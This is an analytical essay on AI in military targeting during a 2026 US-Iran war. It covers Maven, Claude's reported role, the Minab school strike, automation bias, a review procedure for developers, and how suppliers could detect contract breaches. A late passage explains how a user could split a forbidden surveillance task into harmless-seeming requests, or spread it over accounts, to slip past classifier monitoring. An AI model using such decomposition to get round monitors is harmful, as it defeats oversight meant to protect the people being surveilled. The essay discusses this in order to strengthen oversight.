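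The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The US military has confirmed in general terms that it used AI. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that a "variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

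Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Pentagon's AI chief has described the system as combining data, matching units to targets and proposing courses of action. Maven therefore recommended targets and planned strikes, while people approved the strikes and fired the weapons.

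It is less clear how many of the 1,000 targets came from the software. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000.

Accounts of Claude's role conflict too. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Livingstone wrote that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets". These reports may all be accurate, since officers and older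 databases could have supplied the list and Claude could have sorted and annotated it. Ranking would still influence who got hit, because an officer with five hundred candidates and a few hours will start at the top of the list.

Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

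None of Claude's reported work in Iran crosses Anthropic's red line on weapons, because people approved the strikes. The department did not dispute that reasoning. Its spokesman said in February that it didn't want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, 2026). AI was helping to choose targets on a large scale in Iran, and neither side had proposed to forbid that.

### The school in Minab

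On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives a total of 156, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its own investigation. The account of the causes below comes from journalists, most of whom relied on anonymous officials.

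The building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. According to Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and painted in bright colours, and playgrounds were added. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it a military target. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times reported that, according to the preliminary inquiry, Central Command officers then produced the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data.

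Reporters disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the school was probably a planned target, from a list that the military had built over decades and people had reviewed a day or two before the attack. In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to a summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, by the newsletter writer Erfan (2026), the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

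Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools.

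Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts are compatible, because Maven could have taken a wrong label from an old list and presented it as a current recommendation. The software would then have worked as intended, consistent with Palantir's statement, but still contributed to the error. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies current methods can speed up such errors.

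The Pentagon also made this mistake long before it used language models, and it had years to fix its procedures before adding AI to them. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them.

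If these reports are right, the most important contribution in Minab was a database entry. When someone made the entry, it was ordinary intelligence work and probably correct. Under the ICRC's criteria it was an indirect contribution, because no attack was being prepared. It became part of a direct contribution years later, when officers turned it into coordinates. If a developer limited only target recommendation, the limit would not apply to a model that helped maintain the database.

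### Eighty-six seconds per target

If a single team had reviewed all 1,000 targets during the first day without breaks, it would have had about 86 seconds per target. Ten teams sharing the work would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. Spending half an hour on each target would have required 21 teams working around the clock.

The later pace was slower, at 13,000 targets in 30 days. A single team would have had about 3 minutes and 20 seconds per target, or about 33 minutes if ten teams split the targets.

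These figures rest on simple assumptions, because nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were or whether every target got the same attention. They also leave out the targets that reviewers rejected. If reviewers rejected half of what they saw, they would have examined 2,000 candidates on the first day, and the single team's time per candidate would fall to 43 seconds.

Earlier planning would have allowed more time per target. If the military had used the two days before the war to review the same targets, a single team would have had more than four minutes for each. Many of the sites had probably been on the list for years, so analysts could have studied them without hurrying. The 86-second figure therefore measures pressure on the day and can't show how much thought went into a given strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, nevertheless told O'Connor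 that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small".

Even a single team with 86 seconds per target would comply with a rule that required a minute. In Minab, more time might not have helped. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. An officer could have studied the DIA's entry for an hour and become more confident in it. A rule on review would need to cover what reviewers look at as well as how long they look, for instance by requiring a recent image of the site.

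### How far people defer to machines

Review protects civilians only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

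Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians and had to decide from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

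Neither experiment tested trained officers, and the participants knew that nobody would die. Deference to AI also varies with experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Good training might therefore reduce over-reliance.

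People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Evidence from real targeting is scarcer. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system that gave people risk scores based on their calls, contacts and changes of address, and flagged those with the highest scores for possible attack. Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. Israel says that its analysts check targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each strike, but often with little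 review.

The number of mistaken strikes depends on three quantities:

> mistaken strikes = targets recommended × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers approve

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets in a day, 3% of them are wrong, and reviewers approve 65% of the wrong ones, the same rate at which Skitka's students followed bad advice. That would lead to about 20 mistaken strikes, compared with two at 100 targets a day. The real rates in Iran are unknown. Livingstone cites figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, but the system has changed since then. Pace matters even if the software improves, because ten times as many targets cancels out a tenfold drop in the error rate, and hurried reviewers will probably let a larger share of the errors through.

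*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, since the campaign itself may have changed. Supporters of military AI expect it to make strikes more precise, but those who say that the software saves lives need figures to support that claim.

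Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because without checks nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A simple one could have stopped Maven from passing on any target whose latest image was more than a year old. Somebody would then have had to look at Minab again, and the playgrounds were visible in satellite images.

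## How a developer could judge a proposed deployment

A developer with two or three red lines still has to judge every use that doesn't cross them. In war, the most important of these uses is target recommendation, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI rules out. Some companies and one Pentagon office have procedures for judging sensitive uses of AI case by case. None is a complete model for military work, but together they include most of what a developer would need.

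### Reviews that exist already

Microsoft has reviewed what it calls Sensitive Uses of AI since 2019. A product or customer project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

The risk of injury alone would qualify targeting software for review. The review team has handled more than 1,900 submissions, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Nearly 30% of the submissions in that period were systems customized for particular customers, as a military system would often be.

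Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated guide, describes how a case moved through the review. An employee submitted the proposed use, and a colleague with responsible-AI duties gathered the facts, assessed the likely effects on people and looked for an earlier case that settled the question. If there was none, a working group of experts considered the proposal. Today the company's Office of Responsible AI guides the reviews, and a council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer oversees the whole programme. Microsoft therefore makes the decision itself, mostly on evidence from its own teams.

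The reviewers can impose conditions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes one case, Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report. It stays off until a radiologist activates it, and no draft enters a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports before the wider release. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That rate doesn't show whether the drafts were good or busy doctors approved them without checking carefully. A trial of targeting software would have to check whether the accepted answers were correct.

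Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build or deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company distinguishes case-by-case reviews of this kind from "restricted uses", for which it sets specific limits in advance. A developer with red lines could make the same distinction.

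In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its terms for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions depend on whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", and its list of the factors it weighs doesn't mention anyone outside the company who could overrule it. Its best evidence for that judgment is its knowledge of the model. In January 2026, Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. Anthropic knows much less about how the Pentagon uses the model, because it doesn't run the Pentagon's tests and can't see the prompts.

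Anthropic's usage policy still allows exceptions, but they matter less to the Pentagon now. On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Other parts of the government began working more closely with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which cited news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

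The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys prototypes of commercial technology, used worksheets to review its suppliers. It published the worksheets in 2021 to cover a project's planning, development and deployment. A spokesperson called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). Eleven vendors tried them in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that a worksheet took roughly two to six hours, and that several vendors at first gave answers too short to assess, even though each project had a programme manager, a technical expert and support from a responsible AI team. One vendor hesitated to explain how it checked for bias, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

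Successfully completing the worksheets meant only that someone had raised the problems and written them down, not that the vendor had solved them. That record helps whoever has to decide, but they still have to make the decision. Once a system was in use, the military often relied on the vendor to monitor its own performance, and the units using the system rarely set money aside for monitoring.

It is unclear whether the unit still uses the worksheets. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, offers a self-assessment toolkit under the department's new name, and CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* traces it to the worksheets ("RAI" means responsible AI). But the tools have lost political support. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to remove. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, took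 control of both the unit and CDAO in August 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so he also supervises the people who would run such a review for the department.

In human rights due diligence, the procedure in the UN business principles, a company assesses the harm it might be involved in, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. The company makes the decisions, but it should draw on independent experts and consult the people who might be harmed. Microsoft commissioned a human rights assessment of AI in 2018 and another of generative AI in 2024, though these cover whole technologies rather than single deployments. A developer can't consult the drivers on a road that a military drone will film next month, but it could ask an organisation that records civilian casualties to read the plan and point out what usually goes wrong.

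### A procedure assembled from the parts

The steps below are an illustration and not any company's practice.

| Step | What the developer writes down | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the use | The task, inputs, outputs, users and people at risk | The Pentagon's toolkit |
| 2. Place it by distance from harm | The human decisions left between the output and the harm | The Red Cross criteria |
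| 3. Test it against each written line | "Crossed", "not crossed" or "unclear" for every line | Red lines and Microsoft's restricted uses |
| 4. Demand evidence from field conditions | A pass mark set before the trial, then the results | Military testing rules |
| 5. Check the safeguards | Each safeguard and its measured effect | Microsoft's conditions for Smart Impression |
| 6. Name who decides and who hears appeals | Names, and the limits of their powers | Microsoft's office and council |
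| 7. Record the reasons | The decision, the evidence and any dissent | Microsoft's search for earlier cases |
| 8. List the changes that reopen the review | Specific events, and who must report them | Directive 3000.09 |

Suppose a defence contractor wants to use a developer's model to find mobile rocket launchers in drone video of the roads behind an enemy's front.

**Step 1** is to describe the system's task specifically. "Battlefield awareness" would be too vague. CDAO's questions in the Pentagon toolkit include what specific task the system performs, what its inputs and outputs are, and whether a tool without AI could do the job. The contractor answers that drones film about 10,000 vehicles a day, most of them driven by civilians. The model examines each vehicle and sends a picture of any possible launcher to a targeting team, where an officer decides whether to attack.

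There is a good reason to use AI to review drone video. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, recalled that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching it for small anomalies (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

**Step 2.** The model recommends targets, and only the officer's decision and the attack itself come between its output and a death. Target recommendation counts as direct under the Red Cross criteria, so the developer should apply its strictest evidence requirements. For a model that predicted when the drones needed new rotors, a few questions could be enough.

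**Step 3.** The proposal doesn't cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's line on autonomous weapons, because an officer chooses each target. The lines on domestic surveillance don't apply on a foreign battlefield. But Anthropic's general usage policy forbids targeting software, so the contractor would need tailored terms. If it were unclear whether the proposal crossed a line, whoever is responsible for that line should decide, rather than a sales team, which has an interest in reading the line narrowly.

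A developer that stopped here would approve the system.

**Step 4.** The contractor reports that the model flags 95% of real launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of other vehicles (its specificity). Suppose that 1% of the vehicles on these roads are launchers.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
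| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

> share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ 590 = 16%

About five in six flags are wrong, even though both of the contractor's figures are true. There are 99 other vehicles for every launcher, so a 5% error rate among them produces about five false flags for each launcher.

The mix of vehicles in the trial therefore matters as much as the model. On a test range where half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same model would flag 4,750 launchers and 250 other vehicles, so 95% of its flags would be right. A developer should ask for results from trials that include ordinary traffic, dust, bad light, decoys and launchers disguised as lorries.

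Military testing rules help with part of this. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a study of how the US military services buy AI, Navy officer Courtney (2026) explains that the government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model isn't tested on pictures it has already learned. But each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, including the sample sizes and the kinds of simulated attack. Congress ordered the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework.

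Suppose the developer set a pass mark before the trial that required at least 95% of the vehicles recommended to the officer as targets to be launchers. Somebody at the company should have to defend that number, because it allows five wrong vehicles in every hundred. The model scores 16%, so it fails. Without a pass mark set in advance, the contractor could see the result, point to an urgent need and argue, correctly, that 16% is much better than searching at random.

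To pass unaided while still finding 95 launchers, the model could flag at most five of the 9,900 other vehicles, a specificity of about 99.95%. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To demonstrate this specificity, the contractor would have to test the model on about 6,000 ordinary vehicles with no false flags.

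**Step 5.** The contractor might reply that analysts will check the flags before they reach the officer. The developer can calculate how accurate those analysts would have to be. If they approve all 95 launchers, they can approve at most five of the 495 other flagged vehicles, so they must reject 99% of the model's false flags.

That would be hard for analysts to do. Students in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues followed wrong advice about 65% of the time. If analysts did the same, they would approve about 322 of the wrongly flagged vehicles, and only 23% of the recommended targets would be launchers. Two analysts who each caught 90% of the errors would together catch 99%, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, because both would be looking at the same blurred picture with the same flag on it.

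At ten minutes per flag, they would also need about 98 hours for 590 flags, or a little over twelve eight-hour shifts every day. But the Pentagon is speeding up targeting. Stanley told Congress that in the war with Iran, its AI platforms compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

Human review should count as a safeguard only if somebody has measured how often it catches errors. The contractor could mix pictures of known civilian vehicles into the analysts' queue and count how many the analysts approve. On a classified network, the military would have to run this check and certify the result to the developer.

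**Step 6.** The developer's review office decides, without anyone who earns a commission on the contract. Given these figures, it refuses to let the system recommend targets but approves a narrower use, in which a flag only sends a second drone for a closer look. The 495 false flags then waste flying time. The contract must forbid passing a flag to the targeting team until an analyst has identified the vehicle from the new pictures. Otherwise, the team will soon treat flags as recommended targets.

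The contractor can appeal a refusal, and the developer's employees can appeal an approval. A panel with no part in the sale would hear both kinds of appeal, and it should include a lawyer who knows the law of war and someone who has worked in targeting. The panel could correct a mistake in the evidence, for example if launchers turned out to make up 10% of the traffic, but it could not lower the pass mark for the case under appeal, because the mark would then no longer be fixed beforehand.

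The developer also has to assign the work that follows from its decision. CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* is useful because it asks who is responsible for monitoring harm, testing how people could misuse the system and dealing with reported incidents.

**Step 7.** The record contains the description, the pass mark and the date the developer set it, the trial results, the decision and any dissent. If the next proposal concerns boats instead of lorries, the reviewers can start from the same reasoning. After ten decisions, they can see whether they have gradually moved the line. Some of the record will be classified, but the pass mark and the method need not be.

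**Step 8.** The developer reopens the review if it replaces the model, if the military uses the model in another region, with another sensor or with fewer analysts, or if anyone connects the flags directly to a target list or a weapon. It also reopens the review if the traffic changes, because the flags can become less reliable even when the software stays the same. If the enemy hid most of its launchers, so that they made up 0.1% of vehicles, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

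The most common reason to repeat the field trial will be a change of model. The department wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, while its own security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer, according to Courtney. Repeating the full trial for every release would be impractical on a 30-day schedule. Instead, the developer could run each new model on a fixed set of test footage and repeat the trial if the score changed by more than an agreed amount. It should also repeat the trial at regular intervals, because a new model could fail in a way the test footage doesn't reveal.

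### Exceptions in advance and exceptions by telephone

The Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk rested partly on a dispute about exceptions. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders spoke of real-time calls for exceptions.

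The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions apart from its usage policy. That finding is compatible with Michael's account of the meeting, since offering to consider exceptions to a policy is much less than seeking a general power to approve operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, to a software vendor, the use of the company's technology in an operation. He identified no attempt to stop that use, and no one disputes that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection to it.

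The department has a serious argument against making commanders phone a company for exceptions. They can't base plans on permission that the company may refuse. The person who answers may not be cleared to hear the facts and isn't accountable to voters. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

A force that had built a defence around Claude, expecting Anthropic to agree to an exception when called, would in practice depend on the company's answer. This is so even though Anthropic could correctly reply that the contract forbids the use without a call, so the offer to take calls only adds to what the military may do.

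Granting exceptions by telephone also weakens the red line. The developer would have minutes to decide, using facts supplied by the customer that wants the exception, and someone would probably tell it that soldiers will die if it refuses. Few executives would say no. A red line protects very little if the customer can get past it by declaring an emergency, and a developer that did refuse would share the blame for whatever happened next.

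If the two sides agree on an exception in advance, they have time to test it, lawyers can review it, and the commander knows the limits. But they can only cover situations they foresee. One way to deal with this is to follow the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons, which specifies an official and a condition without describing every emergency. A contract could similarly let a specific official invoke an exception alone, provided that the exception expires after a week and the developer receives a report within three days. The developer would lose its veto over the individual case but could refuse to renew an exception that the military had abused.

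In the vehicle example, the developer could agree beforehand to let flags go straight to the targeting team when radar has just traced a rocket to a specific location. Suppose trials show that half of the vehicles close to a fresh launch site are launchers. Then 95% of the flags there would be right, and the system would meet the pass mark without analysts. This exception relies on better evidence, whereas an exception based only on urgency would not reduce the error rate.

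The contract should also specify which tests an exception depends on. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, as Courtney describes. If the board waived a field trial the developer was relying on, the exception should lapse.

### Objections to leaving the review to a company

The department can fairly say that a company's reviewers don't know enough to judge a deployment. They haven't seen the intelligence, the plan or the alternatives, and a system that looks reckless to them may be the safest one available to a unit under fire. Security clearances solve part of this problem. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to the details of an operation.

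Reviewers need less secret information than people who raise this objection assume. To reject the vehicle model, they needed two error rates, the share of launchers in the traffic, and the number of analysts. They didn't need to know which road it was. If even those figures are too sensitive, the military can run the calculation itself and certify that the system meets the pass mark, though the developer would then have to take the military's word for it. A good review requires both the military and the developer to disclose things they would rather keep to themselves. Most of the Defense Innovation Unit's vendors that reached the deployment stage, for example, were slow or reluctant to share how they ran and maintained their models.

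Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. The reviewers work for a company that wants the contract, and a refusal may send the customer to a competitor. Reviewers also consider a use only if someone submits it, which can depend on people close to the sale. At Microsoft, the responsible-AI staff who work on custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the recent Sensitive Use cases.

A pass mark fixed in advance helps because the company would have to break its own written rule to sell a deployment that falls short. Written reasons and a right of appeal for employees make it harder to break the rule quietly. The Defense Innovation Unit recommended including the cost of this work in the contract from the start, so that a careful vendor doesn't have to pay for it out of its profit. These measures don't help if the board is willing to change the pass mark for everyone to get the revenue.

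Reviewers can err towards refusal too. They may be blamed for a strike that kills a family, but hardly anyone will trace a soldier's death to a tool they turned down. The record should therefore include an estimate of the harm a refusal would cause. For the vehicle model, that could be how many launchers analysts would miss without it and how many rockets those launchers would probably fire.

A developer also cannot foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model. Stanley counts more than 50,000 users of the Maven platform, and some of them will find uses that no reviewer imagined. The developer can approve only the described use, for a limited time, and treat all other uses as not yet approved. This approach suits a specialised product such as the vehicle model better than a chatbot that soldiers use for many different jobs. For the chatbot, the developer could review only the uses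 closest to harm and apply its general policy to the rest.

A narrow approval also works only if the contract makes it binding, which an "any lawful use" clause would not. Even then, an analyst short of time may start copying flags into the target list. The developer should reopen the review if that happens, but if it can't monitor the network, it will learn of the change only if the military reports it.

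## How anyone would know that a line had been crossed

If the Department of War had used Claude Gov for something its contract forbade, Anthropic would probably not have known. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in August 2026 that the company could not see the department's prompts or their risk scores, and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. The two red lines had no safeguard beyond the contract's wording and whatever the model had learned in training to refuse.

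If an insider had told Anthropic about a breach, the company could have complained, sued, or stopped supplying new models. But the copy already on the network would have kept working, because a deployed model doesn't change by itself and the department decides when to replace it.

The court took many of these facts from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that it might sabotage the military, so it had a reason to stress how little control it had. In March, however, the blogger thezvi had written that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse or flag requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The declaration is better evidence than a blog post that relies partly on private sources, though the arrangements may have varied between platforms.

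A supplier could ask the customer how it uses the model instead of monitoring it, but asking can count against the supplier. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation, and Emil Michael later listed the question among his reasons for calling the company a risk. The court noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job.

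### What OpenAI can see from the cloud

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines because its models run only in the cloud, behind its own classifiers. It also has cleared staff on hand and the right to terminate the contract, which give it far more control than Anthropic had. The verification is independent of the department but not of OpenAI, which would lose money and face embarrassment if it found a breach.

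It also depends on whether a classifier can work out what a request is for. Brad Carson's hypothetical government lawyer would defend asking a model who went to a mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York. A classifier should catch that question if someone types it in full. But a user could split the work into smaller requests:

- Write a program that finds where each device in a table spends the night.
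- Match these coordinates to street addresses.
- Sort the addresses by how often their devices came within fifty metres of this point.

A delivery company might ask for any of these, and none of them mentions Americans, religion or surveillance. Once the model has written the program, the user can run it on a million people's records without sending anything more to OpenAI.

A monitor that reads an account's whole history has a better chance of detecting this, since the three requests look more suspicious together than separately. Detection is also easier when the model works as an agent and does the entire job inside OpenAI's cloud, because the monitor then has access to every step and the data. A determined user could still spread the work over several accounts or do the last step with ordinary software.

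Most users would have no reason to go to such trouble. In the cases where the department and its critics disagree, such as searches of purchased data, the analyst would probably believe the search was lawful and describe it openly. The classifier could then find the search easily, and the argument would be about what the contract means.

Weapons are harder to detect from the text of a request. In the arrangement described earlier, a cloud model finds tanks in drone video and other software steers the drones towards them. The classifier would receive pictures of a road and a request for the coordinates of every tank, and it would receive the same input if the coordinates were going to an analyst's map. Requests that arrive several times a second, all night, suggest that nobody is typing them, but plenty of harmless software also sends requests that way. To find out whether the model is directing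 a weapon, somebody has to look at what receives its answers.

OpenAI's engineers might be able to tell that a line had been crossed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment of 27 February that lets the company send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer who helps connect the model to other software could recognise that it was being connected to a weapon. But the amendment gives the engineers the job of helping the military use the system, and someone who is there to make a connection work may not be the best person to object to it.

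The number of people needed to review flagged requests depends mostly on the classifiers' error rate. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day and the classifiers wrongly flag one in a thousand. At five minutes each, the 1,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours to review, a manageable workload for ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one request in a hundred, OpenAI would need more than a hundred cleared reviewers. OpenAI gives no error rates in its account of the agreement. The reviewers would also need information that isn't in the request, such as where the data came from and who authorised the search, and having a clearance doesn't entitle them to it.

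Little is public about how the monitoring has worked in practice. The February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before release. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though this may mean nothing, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, handles controlled unclassified information, so even a good record there would be weak evidence about the classified system.

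It is also unclear how much OpenAI's classifiers are allowed to block. The company says it has full discretion over them, but the contract permits "all lawful purposes". According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about that phrase because they believed a supplier who accepted it could not deliberately build a system to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If that reading is right, OpenAI can block only what the rest of the contract forbids, so the disputed meanings of "intentionally" and "requires human control" also determine what its classifiers may block.

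### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the best-documented case of a technology company enforcing its terms against a military customer, journalists found the breach before the company did. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

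The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may have belonged to other units. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

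In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in other providers' clouds.

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. The lawyers didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found support for parts of the story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The May review had also relied on employees and company documents, but the second one started from specific allegations about a particular unit,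 kind of data and location, and business records can confirm such allegations even if they would rarely raise suspicion on their own.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access". The company continued to protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

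By then, seven weeks had passed since the article. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft had ended its own involvement, apparently without stopping the surveillance.

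The Microsoft case casts doubt on the idea that a company's staff will notice a breach because they work alongside the customer. According to an internal document, Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200. Some had served in the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that "you don't have to be a genius" to guess what the audio files were. Microsoft says it never knew the unit was using its services to monitor civilians. Both accounts may be true if staff in Israel guessed and nobody told headquarters.

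The head of Microsoft Israel left in 2026 after the company investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that a central question was whether the subsidiary had been open enough with its parent. In autumn 2025, Microsoft had already given employees an anonymous way to report misuse, and its follow-up steps include a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance can see a breach but be forbidden to describe it to head office. OpenAI's contract would need to name a cleared person at the company whom its engineers may tell about a breach and who has the power to act.

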